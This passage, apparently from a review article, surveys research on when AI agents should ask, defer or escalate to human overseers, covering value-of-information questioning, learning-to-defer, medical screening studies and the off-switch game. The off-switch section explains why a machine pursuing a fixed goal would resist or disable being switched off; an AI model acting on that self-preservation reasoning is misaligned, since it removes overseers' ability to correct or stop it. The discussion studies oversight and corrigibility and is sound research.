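Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agent had to guess an animal from a list of 100, diagnose a patient from a list of 15 conditions, choose a flight for someone after seeing five of their earlier choices, and buy a product based on a shopping request with some details removed. They compared the method with agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that stopped asking when their stated confidence reached a threshold, trying several settings of each. They report that the method matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, though they appear to have counted some small shortfalls as matches.

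The animal and medical tasks share a combined score, with 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. The published totals correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis. The results below are for GPT-4.1 with a penalty of 0.01 per question.

| Method | Questions per animal | Animals right | Questions per diagnosis | Diagnoses right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 11.8 | 76% | 8.1 | 78% | 14.14 |
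| Stop at 90% confidence | 8.5 | 59% | 6.5 | 65% | 11.49 |
| Fixed number | 20 | 87% | 10 | 78% | 14.40 |

The value-of-information agent beat the best confidence threshold because it asked more questions. But 90% was the highest threshold in the published results for this model, and a stricter one might have narrowed the gap. Asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher than either, because the cost per question was close to zero. When the cost rose to 0.05, that policy's score fell to 6.00, while the value-of-information agent scored 9.07 and the best fixed number of questions, ten, scored 8.30. The method's main advantage is therefore that nobody has to retune it when the cost changes.

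The value-of-information agent also adjusts to the stakes within a single setting. In one animal game, it stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and guessed correctly, because another question was worth no more than its cost of 0.05. The threshold agent kept asking until question 17. In a medical case, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions with 90% confidence in the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70, and it reached the right diagnosis after thirteen.

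The model supplied every probability in these calculations: how likely each possibility was, how the user would reply and what to believe afterwards. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably well calibrated for animals and less so for diagnoses. With Gemini, the method did worse than the best alternative when a question cost 0.10 or 0.20. At 0.20, the value-of-information agent scored −0.96, while the best policy, asking nothing, scored 0. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost would do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

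Step 4 is one place where this could happen. Accurate probabilities stay the same on average as evidence comes in, but a language model's probabilities are not guaranteed to do so when it restates them after an imagined reply. Suppose the model raised its probability from 0.90 to 0.97 whichever answer it imagined about the customer records. The question would seem to cut the expected loss from 10 to 3, although the agent would learn nothing from the answer.

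Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for this reason that designers should not rely on a language model's own probabilities as the agent's estimates of what is true. A model can assign high probability to its next word while the right action remains uncertain, and in tests its predictions have often broken the rules of consistent updating. They propose a separate controller that tracks a few quantities, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and learns from measured outcomes how much weight to give each model's or tool's report. The controller would decide whether to ask, stop or call in an expert by comparing the value of the information with what it takes to get it. They acknowledge that the controller could still go wrong if it counted related reports as independent evidence. Their paper is a proposal with worked sketches, so it does not show how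 much such a controller would improve on Dong and colleagues' method.

### When the overseer can correct a mistake

Dong and colleagues' agent gets one attempt. But in much everyday work, the user can look at the result and say what is wrong with it, so the agent can also learn what the user wants by acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this by estimating the value of acting, receiving a correction and acting again. Their agent asks a question first only if asking is better.

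When the database keeps deleted records for thirty days, for instance, the agent does better to delete a record and wait for complaints than to ask first. This works only if someone notices a mistake in time. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test, a language model played the user, checked every answer against what the user was supposed to want and objected if it fell short. A real overseer may not notice that a customer's record is missing until the thirty days are over.

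The test used ambiguous questions like those a person might type into a search engine. When the simulated user could correct a small Llama model, the paper's method needed fewer questions and corrections in total, and every other method needed more.

They also tried their method on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without any examples of other users, it satisfied about 50% of the preferences, nearly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and used about a fifth as many questions as that model. The examples may account for some of its advantage over the trained model, so the comparison with the agent that always asked is better evidence that most of that agent's questions were not worth asking.

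### Searching the records or asking

An agent that lacks a fact can often look for it before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent buying supplies for a manager who has not said how long a delivery may take. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, the agent can search those records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question, which waits until the manager is free. If the agent finds the limit before the manager answers, it withdraws the question.

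Let *p* be the probability that the fact is in the records at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next search succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*].

The numerator is the chance that the fact is there, *k* searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that *k* searches fail, whether or not the fact is there. If *p* is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds falls quickly as *k* grows.

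| Failed searches | Probability the fact is in the records | Probability the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Each failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find, so the agent should eventually give up. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work should send its question after a certain number of failures and stop searching after a different number, even if the question is still unanswered. The numbers differ because asking interrupts the human, and a successful search can prevent that interruption only if the agent has not yet asked.

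Suppose that each period of delay counts as a loss of 1, each search as 0.1, and the manager's time to answer as 1, and that the manager is free in half of all periods. While a question is waiting, a successful search saves the manager's time to answer and an expected wait of two periods, a total of 3. Another search is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The chance is still above this threshold after four failures but not after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth. When to send the question depends on the loss from interrupting the manager. If that loss is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failure, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six, which is one more failure than it would accept if the question were already waiting.

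### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty to do should sometimes ask its question earlier. The expected costs below assume the same costs as before, with an interruption cost of 1, a 0.5 probability that the fact is in the records, and a search that always finds it if it is there.

| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
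| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching. An agent with work left has to put that work aside to search, but it can keep working while the manager answers. The saving in this example is small, but the change of policy raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra period of work increased the expected number of answers from the manager in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

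The ability to withdraw a question can have the same effect. An agent that must stop searching once it asks will wait to ask, but if it can withdraw the question, it can ask early without giving up any options. Allowing withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting and increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. A designer who judges agents by how rarely they interrupt people would therefore reject some of the best policies.

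### Several agents sharing one overseer

When one person oversees several agents, a question from one also delays the others. In the database example, suppose three other agents are waiting for the same overseer and each would lose 2 from the extra delay. Asking then causes a total loss of 11 instead of 5, so the agent does better to delete the records without asking, at an expected loss of 10. The agent can calculate this only if it knows how its question would affect the other agents.

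Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on the individual task can always give the best order for answering waiting questions. This rules out scoring each question by its urgency and by how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, then having the overseer take the highest score first. Their counterexample has three agents. Agent A's task is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and its answer is in the records with probability 0.75. Agent B's delay cost is 1 and its probability is 0.10. Agent C's delay cost is 0.5, and only the overseer can help it. The overseer is always free but answers one question per period, and the costs of searching and asking are very small.

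| Agents waiting | Total cost if the overseer answers A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

With two agents, the overseer should help A first, because delaying A does more harm and B can wait. Once C is added, the overseer should help B first, even though A and B haven't changed. A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the overseer free to help C. If the overseer helped A first instead, B's search would probably fail, and B and C would both have to queue. A fixed score for each agent therefore can't give the right order in both cases.

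Calculating the best order exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues instead solve each task alone and each pair of tasks together, which shows how much the two delay each other by sharing the overseer. They add up these costs to estimate the effect of each decision. On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy's cost was on average 0.07% above that of the best possible policy, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than that of having each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

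Most of that saving comes from weighing searches against questions sensibly within each task. A policy that did this but ignored the other agents averaged only 1.24% above the lowest possible cost, though it was 21% above in the worst case. Accounting for sharing matters more with more agents, and it saved 12% with 48 tasks.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small test in which agents using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the purchasing work and a program stood in for the manager. The agents worked on four tasks at a time, with ten sets of tasks for each combination of costs and manager availability. They made all 640 supplier choices correctly and always recognised whether a search had found the delivery limit. The researchers' policy had the lowest average cost in every combination, though it tied with asking every question when the manager was always free and searching was expensive. When the manager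 was free only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, it saved an average of 11% compared with the policy that ignored the other agents. The saving varied widely between the ten sets, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, but the average was close to the 9% the model had predicted. Because the agents made no mistakes, the test measured only how well the policies coordinated them.

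The model assumes that the overseer's answers and any search results are always correct. It also never lets an agent act on its best guess, which Dong and colleagues' agent does whenever another question isn't worth asking. Under this model, the database agent, which can reasonably delete records at a probability of 0.977, would have to keep searching or asking until it was certain. If the model allowed guesses, the agent would probably ask fewer questions. Each question would also be less valuable if the model allowed for wrong answers.

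Someone also has to estimate the probabilities that a fact is in the records, that a search will find it, and that the overseer is free. Wang and colleagues tested their policy with wrong values for these probabilities on 144 of the simulated cases. Its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the lowest possible, but in one case underestimating the overseer's availability raised the cost to 10% above the lowest possible. A company that logs its agents' searches and questions could estimate all three probabilities from past tasks.

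## Learning from data when to hand a case to a person

In the calculations so far, someone has to supply the overseer's reliability, usually as a single number for all cases. If a designer has good records of what the machine answered, what the person answered and what turned out to be true, a learning algorithm can instead use them to fit a rule for deciding which of the two should handle each new case.

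The earliest work did not model the person who takes over the case. C. K. Chow studied character-recognition systems with a reject option, meaning they could decline to identify a character, and in 1970 analysed the trade-off between a system's accuracy and how often it declines. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain that the reject option assumes a constant cost *c* for declining, so the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. Here *c* is a fraction of the cost of an error. For the customer records, it is 5/100, which gives the deferral threshold of 0.95.

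When a machine declines to decide a case, the person who decides instead may be wrong too. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that takes this into account. They describe a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A model with a reject option would pass those cases to a doctor because it is uncertain about them. But if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model may do better to answer despite its uncertainty. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person has the same loss on every case.

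### Handing over the easier cases

Learning to defer fits two functions together. One gives the machine's answer to a case, and the other decides who answers, with *r* = 0 for the machine and *r* = 1 for the person. Let *A* be 1 if the machine's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *H* be the same for the person's answer. The loss on one case is then

(1 − *r*) × *A* + *r* × (*H* + *c*).

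Training looks for the pair of functions with the lowest average loss over the recorded cases. Mozannar and Sontag prove that if asking carries no penalty, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. If asking carries a penalty *c*, the person's probability of being right must exceed the machine's by at least *c*. This is the first section's threshold for a fallible overseer, except that the overseer's reliability *q* now varies by case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) sets a separate penalty for consulting each of several experts, so the same approach could choose between a clerk and a department head.

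Suppose half of the customer records belong to households and half to companies. The overseer knows many of the households but struggles to tell apart the companies' similarly named subsidiaries. The agent handles companies better than the overseer does, though not as well as it handles households.

| Records | Agent is right | Overseer is right | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking |
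|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 0.92 | 0.99 | 8 | 6 |
| Companies | 0.88 | 0.80 | 12 | 25 |

The agent should ask about the households, even though they are easier for it, and decide about the companies itself, at a cost of 900 for 100 records. If it asked whenever its confidence was below 0.95, it would ask about every record, at a cost of 1,550. With a threshold of 0.90, it would ask only about the companies, at a cost of 1,650. Using the overseer's average reliability of 0.895 gives a threshold of 0.845, so the agent would never ask, at a cost of 1,000. No confidence threshold can bring the cost below 1,000, because any threshold that sends households to the overseer also sends companies.

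### Training the machine for the cases it will keep

A designer could fit the two parts separately, by training the machine to be as accurate as possible on every case, estimating how often the person is right on each kind of case, and comparing that with the machine's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this leads to the best rule if the model is flexible enough and there is enough data. But a simpler model will waste some of its limited capacity on cases the person will handle anyway.

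In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the machine can only separate the classes with a straight line. If the machine trains on everyone, its line fits neither group well. If it hands over the larger group, a line can fit the smaller one. In 200 simulations of this problem, training the classifier and the rule for handing over cases together beat training them separately by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and roughly matched a system that was told which group each case belonged to. But this gain came only with a modified loss that left out the machine's accuracy on cases the person got right. With the standard loss, the machine was still trained to fit every case and did no better than with separate training.

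Joint training also helped when data was scarce. In a test with photographs of ten kinds of object, five of which a simulated expert knew, joint training on 2,000 images produced 70.1% correct answers and separate training 62.3%. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated the person from the answers of real annotators. The jointly trained system got 96.3% right and handed over 48% of the images, while the separately trained system got 95.1% right and handed over only 21%. Asking was free in this test. At the prices in the database example, the jointly trained system would have cost about 613 per hundred images and the separately trained one 594. A designer who wants the benefit of joint training therefore needs to include the cost of asking from the start.

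Higher overall accuracy can also hide harm to a particular group. Mozannar and Sontag tested separate training on tweets, with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on all of them. They measured how much more often the system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the machine alone and 0.03 for the moderator, but 0.45 for the two together. Joint training did not significantly reduce this gap. Madras and colleagues suggest penalizing such differences in error rates in the loss.

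### Surrogate losses and calibration

The loss above is hard to minimise because it counts mistakes. A small adjustment to a neural network usually changes none of its answers, so the count stays the same and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the real loss.

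Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two possible answers. They treat "ask the person" as one more answer. The network gives each option a share, and the shares add up to 1. Training rewards a larger share for the correct answer and, whenever the person was right, a larger share for asking. The system picks the option with the largest share. If the agent puts the probability of a duplicate at 0.90 and the overseer is right with probability 0.98, the ideal shares are about 0.455 for "duplicate", 0.05 for "separate" and 0.495 for "ask", so the agent asks.

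Consistency is a guarantee about unlimited models, so it doesn't help with the straight-line example. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) considers another guarantee, that minimising the surrogate will find a solution that makes no mistakes if one exists within the model's limits. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) notes that Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks this guarantee, and develops losses that have both guarantees.

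A consistent surrogate can still produce poor probabilities. The system estimates the person's reliability by dividing the share for asking by the total of the other shares, so a share of 0.495 gives 0.495/0.505 = 0.98. But a trained network may give asking a share above one half, which makes the result greater than 1 and therefore not a valid probability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happened for 39.4% of the images in one test. Even after they rounded these values down to 1, the estimates of the person's reliability were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points. In their alternative, the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction about each option, including whether the person will be right. This reduced the average error to 3.0 points without making the system less accurate.

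This kind of calibration concerns the person's chance of being right, and it matters more when asking itself incurs a loss. If the overseer's true reliability is 0.93 but the system estimates it at 1, the agent will ask about the customer records at an expected loss of 12, although deleting them would incur a loss of only 10.

### A test in medical screening

Joint training is possible only if the designer can retrain the model. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model often cannot. Hospitals often cannot either, because regulators might not allow them to alter an approved diagnostic system. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also describes a two-stage approach, in which the designer starts with a finished model and fits only the rule for handing over cases.

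Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested the two-stage approach with a system called CoDoC, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023. CoDoC uses three things from each past case: the diagnostic AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion, and the truth according to a biopsy or laboratory test. It estimates from these how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because positive cases are rare and the raw figures would be erratic. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better, which can be anywhere on the scale. A separate setting controls how it balances missed cancers against false alarms.

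The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC to 12,169 other cases, including 243 cancers, and used about 48,600 more cases to choose between versions of it.

| Method | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
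|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

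With the last setting, CoDoC found about as many cancers as two readers, while the average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. It raised about a fifth fewer false alarms according to the rates in the table, though the paper's abstract gives 25%. The setting that finds more cancers is harder to judge. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its false-alarm rate as no worse than two readers', but their test allowed a difference of up to five percentage points. In this group of women, this setting would have produced roughly 18 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found.

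A second test used a different AI system and American mammograms that one person had read. CoDoC cleared 90.9% of the healthy women, compared with 84.5% for the reader, found the same share of cancers, and needed 53% fewer readings. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so the detection rate is uncertain.

Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. For three of the systems, deferring some cases to radiologists raised the share of healthy people cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without missing significantly more tuberculosis. Deferral didn't improve the two most accurate systems. To test whether a better rule would help, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage, but there was still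 almost no improvement. A rule that uses only the confidence score can't help if the radiologists are no better than the AI at any score.

These were all simulations on past records, in which the clinicians had made their decisions without seeing the AI's output. Google DeepMind, where several of the researchers worked, calls the settings "hypothetical" (2023). A later study of liver disease, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, built on CoDoC and reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring, and learning to defer depends on differences like this.

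CoDoC uses either the AI's opinion or the clinicians', never a combination. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) argues that this can waste information. If a machine has a patient's vital signs and a doctor has taken an oral history, a model that receives both may do better than either alone. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) similarly lets a system pay for an expert's answer and then correct it before use. An agent that asks about the customer records can do the same by weighing the reply against the billing histories.

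### Handing over partway through a task

Reading a mammogram involves one decision, but an agent makes many, and each can affect the next. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) points out that earlier methods considered each decision separately. Its system learns a model of how actions affect what happens later, and uses it to compare handing the case over now with waiting one more step. This resembles Shaikh's stopping problem, except that the patient's condition can get worse while the system waits.

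*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) describes a method in which a machine produces the beginning of a sequence and an expert finishes it. The paper treats each possible handover point as a separate expert, so it can reuse the existing theory of deferring to multiple experts. Adding experts tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, and neighbouring handover points hardly differ, so the designer can restrict handovers to a few places. For an agent, a sensible place might be just before a deletion or a payment.

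In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on records of past human interventions, including how helpful each one was and how much progress the robot made alone. The robot learned to ask when help was likely to be useful, which isn't always when it is stuck. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, this made exploration more efficient, reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novice operators without slowing experts.

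A rule that works well at each step may still be wrong about the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated about the final result. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, it completes about 60% of its tasks without a mistake. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of tasks, it completes 95% without a mistake. You can't tell these two agents apart from records of individual steps unless the records show which steps belong to the same task.

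### The thresholds language models already have

A language model has its own tendencies about when to escalate (hand a decision to a person), even if nobody has fitted a rule for it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these tendencies in eight models from four families. The models predicted real human decisions: whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, such as 91%. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

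DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different accuracy figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. They treat this as the model's implied threshold. The last column below shows how many times worse an error would have to be than asking a question for that threshold to be right, calculated with the formula from the first section.

| Model | Implied threshold | Cost of error / cost of asking |
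|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the trend in the data, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The other thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, because the models had no information about how bad an error or an escalation would be. But a company that switches from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini is, in effect, treating an error as one-fifth as serious as before. A model's threshold could not be predicted from its size, family or confidence. For example, Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy more than any other model, yet it was among the most reluctant to act.

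DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. The figures show how often each model's choice matched this threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

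Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it could also reason about them. It helped GPT-5-mini even at the lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because OpenAI does not let users turn the model's reasoning off completely. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 cases each, versus 250 for the others, so small differences may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy figure, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. They used six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and three of the four kinds of decision. The trained model made the right choice every time in eleven of twelve tests, including those on film preferences, which it had not seen in training. It scored 98.3% in the other test.

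When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. Even these scores overstate its ability, because at extreme cost ratios almost any guess leads to the right choice. If an error costs 50 times as much as a question, the threshold is 98%, and the model will escalate whether it guesses 75% or 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the guess matters, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The training had taught the model to apply a threshold to a given probability, but not to estimate that probability.

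That estimate has to come from another source, and past cases are an obvious one. The accuracy figures in this experiment came from a simple rule fitted to the same kind of data, and a company could produce similar figures from its own agent's history. The experiment treats the recorded human decision as the truth, so escalating a case always counts as correct. In this respect it is closer to Chow's reject option than to learning to defer.

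### When the records go out of date

The main objection to a learned rule is that it is based on past data. The cases may change, the company may replace the model, and the person may become better, worse or more tired.

A new model is perhaps the easiest change to deal with. The two small GPT-5 models have thresholds 38 percentage points apart, so a rule fitted to one could be badly wrong for the other. But the designer can refit the rule by running the new model on the old cases, since the records of the person's answers remain valid. This works well for separate decisions such as reading X-rays. It is harder for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, because a new model may take a path that the old records don't cover.

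Learning when to defer on new kinds of cases requires new records, though sometimes only a few. Dvijotham and colleagues took the AI from their British study to an American screening centre, where it was less accurate. After they refitted CoDoC to 8,783 local cases, it cleared 3.2 percentage points more of the healthy women than the centre's own readers did, with 55% fewer readings. They report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem, in which an agent has no access to the expert during training and must decide when to hand over control in an unfamiliar environment. They released a set of test environments for comparing methods.

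People's reliability can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues trained a system that accounts for how far the person is into a session and whether their recent answers were right. They tested it on sequences of 50 images, with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. It got 93.7% to 94.8% of the images right, compared with 90.4% to 93.9% for a standard system that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, though for one annotator the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

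Most of this improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. When Mou and colleagues withheld all information about whether recent answers were right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points. That information was more useful when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added at most about 0.6 points. The method therefore works well for a person who tires at the same time every day, but there is less evidence that it can handle sudden changes. Mou and colleagues recommend testing it with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

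*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that, as it works, updates its estimate of how accurate a language model is at each level of stated confidence. It also takes into account how many cases are already waiting for a human reviewer. But the system receives human feedback only on the cases it hands over, and often after a delay. Mou and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a system that rarely asks a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered.

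Asking an occasional trial question would help the agent notice when the overseer's reliability changes. Suppose the overseer's reliability has fallen from 0.98 to 0.90, so the agent, whose own reliability is also 0.90, has stopped asking about the customer records. A trial question has an expected loss of 15, compared with 10 for acting, so asking about one case in twenty adds an average of 0.25 per case. If the overseer recovers and the agent doesn't notice, its expected loss is 3 higher on every case than if it asked. The trial questions are therefore worth asking if the agent has many cases ahead of it. However, it may need dozens of answers to tell a reliability of 0.90 from one of 0.98, and someone has to check whether each answer was right.

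Much of the work people give to agents does not come with records like these. CoDoC had tens of thousands of mammograms and a biopsy to settle the difficult ones, whereas a company may clean up its customer database once a year. Some questions also have no independently correct answer to record. If the overseer wants to keep two entries for the same customer because two sales teams use them, no later test can show that this preference was wrong, and the agent can learn about it only from the overseer.

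## Deferring because the person knows what is wanted

Some researchers base the whole case for deferring on what only the overseer knows, such as whether two sales teams need separate entries for the same customer. If an agent is unsure what the person it works for wants, it should expect to do better by letting them make the final decision, because their decision reflects that knowledge.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this argument its standard form. The paper examines when a machine would let people switch it off. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper instead proposes a machine that serves a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. Switching a machine off is an extreme way of refusing what it is about to do, so the same model applies to an agent that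 asks before merging two records.

### The off-switch game

The game has one agent, one person and one possible action, which is worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first. It can act at once (which in the original story includes disabling the off switch), do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or refuse it. Both players receive the same payoff because the agent aims to benefit the person.

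| Agent's choice | If the person would allow it | If the person would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |

A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and refuses when it is negative, so waiting always yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0. That can't be less than *U*, and it can't be less than 0. Its average therefore can't be less than the average from acting or from doing nothing:

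E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

So deferring to a rational person is never worse in expectation, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the result that free information never has a negative expected value.

Suppose merging the two customer entries is worth 40 to the overseer if they prefer a single entry, and −60 if the sales teams need both. Leaving the entries alone is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of +40, merging now is worth 100*p* − 60 on average, and deferring is worth 40*p*.

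| Probability of +40 | Merge now | Leave alone | Defer | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0 | 32 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 35 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 39 | 0 | 39.6 | 0.6 |

When *p* is 0.60, the agent is indifferent between merging and not merging, and the overseer's decision is worth 24. At 0.95 it is worth only 3. The proof assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If a question reduces it by 5, an agent at 0.95 should merge without asking, and the agent should ask only when *p* is between 0.125 and about 0.917. The theorem's "never worse" then no longer holds, and the agent must compare the gain from asking with the loss, as with Horvitz's two thresholds for LookOut.

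The argument also holds only if the person's choice depends on what they want. If a power cut stopped half of all merges at random, waiting would be worth 17.5 at 0.95, halfway between the value of merging and the value of doing nothing. An agent that believes its overseer stops merges at random has no reason to wait for the overseer's decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that an agent did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Keeping it permanently unsure, so that it always asked, made it less useful. Excess uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from, because it also had to work out which one to propose.

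### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent deciding whether to defer must weigh its own uncertainty against the person's unreliability. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is unreliable.

In the merging example, suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. At *p* = 0.95, deferring is worth 38 − 41*e* and merging now is worth 35, so merging now is better once *e* exceeds about 7%, even with no penalty for asking. At *p* = 0.99, the limit is about 1.5%. At *p* = 0.60, deferring is better as long as the overseer is right more than half the time.

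Nearly all of this loss comes from wrong refusals. If the overseer approves everything, including the bad merges, the agent gets the same 35 it would have had by merging, minus the small loss from asking. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) who missed hidden defects in an agent's code made this kind of mistake. But an overseer who catches every bad merge and refuses 8% of the good ones makes deferring worse than acting.

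Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where e is the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 20, the person would refuse a merge worth 40 about 12% of the time and allow one worth −60 about 5% of the time. If the agent is 95% confident that the merge is worth 40 rather than −60, deferring would be worth 33.3, so it should still merge without asking.

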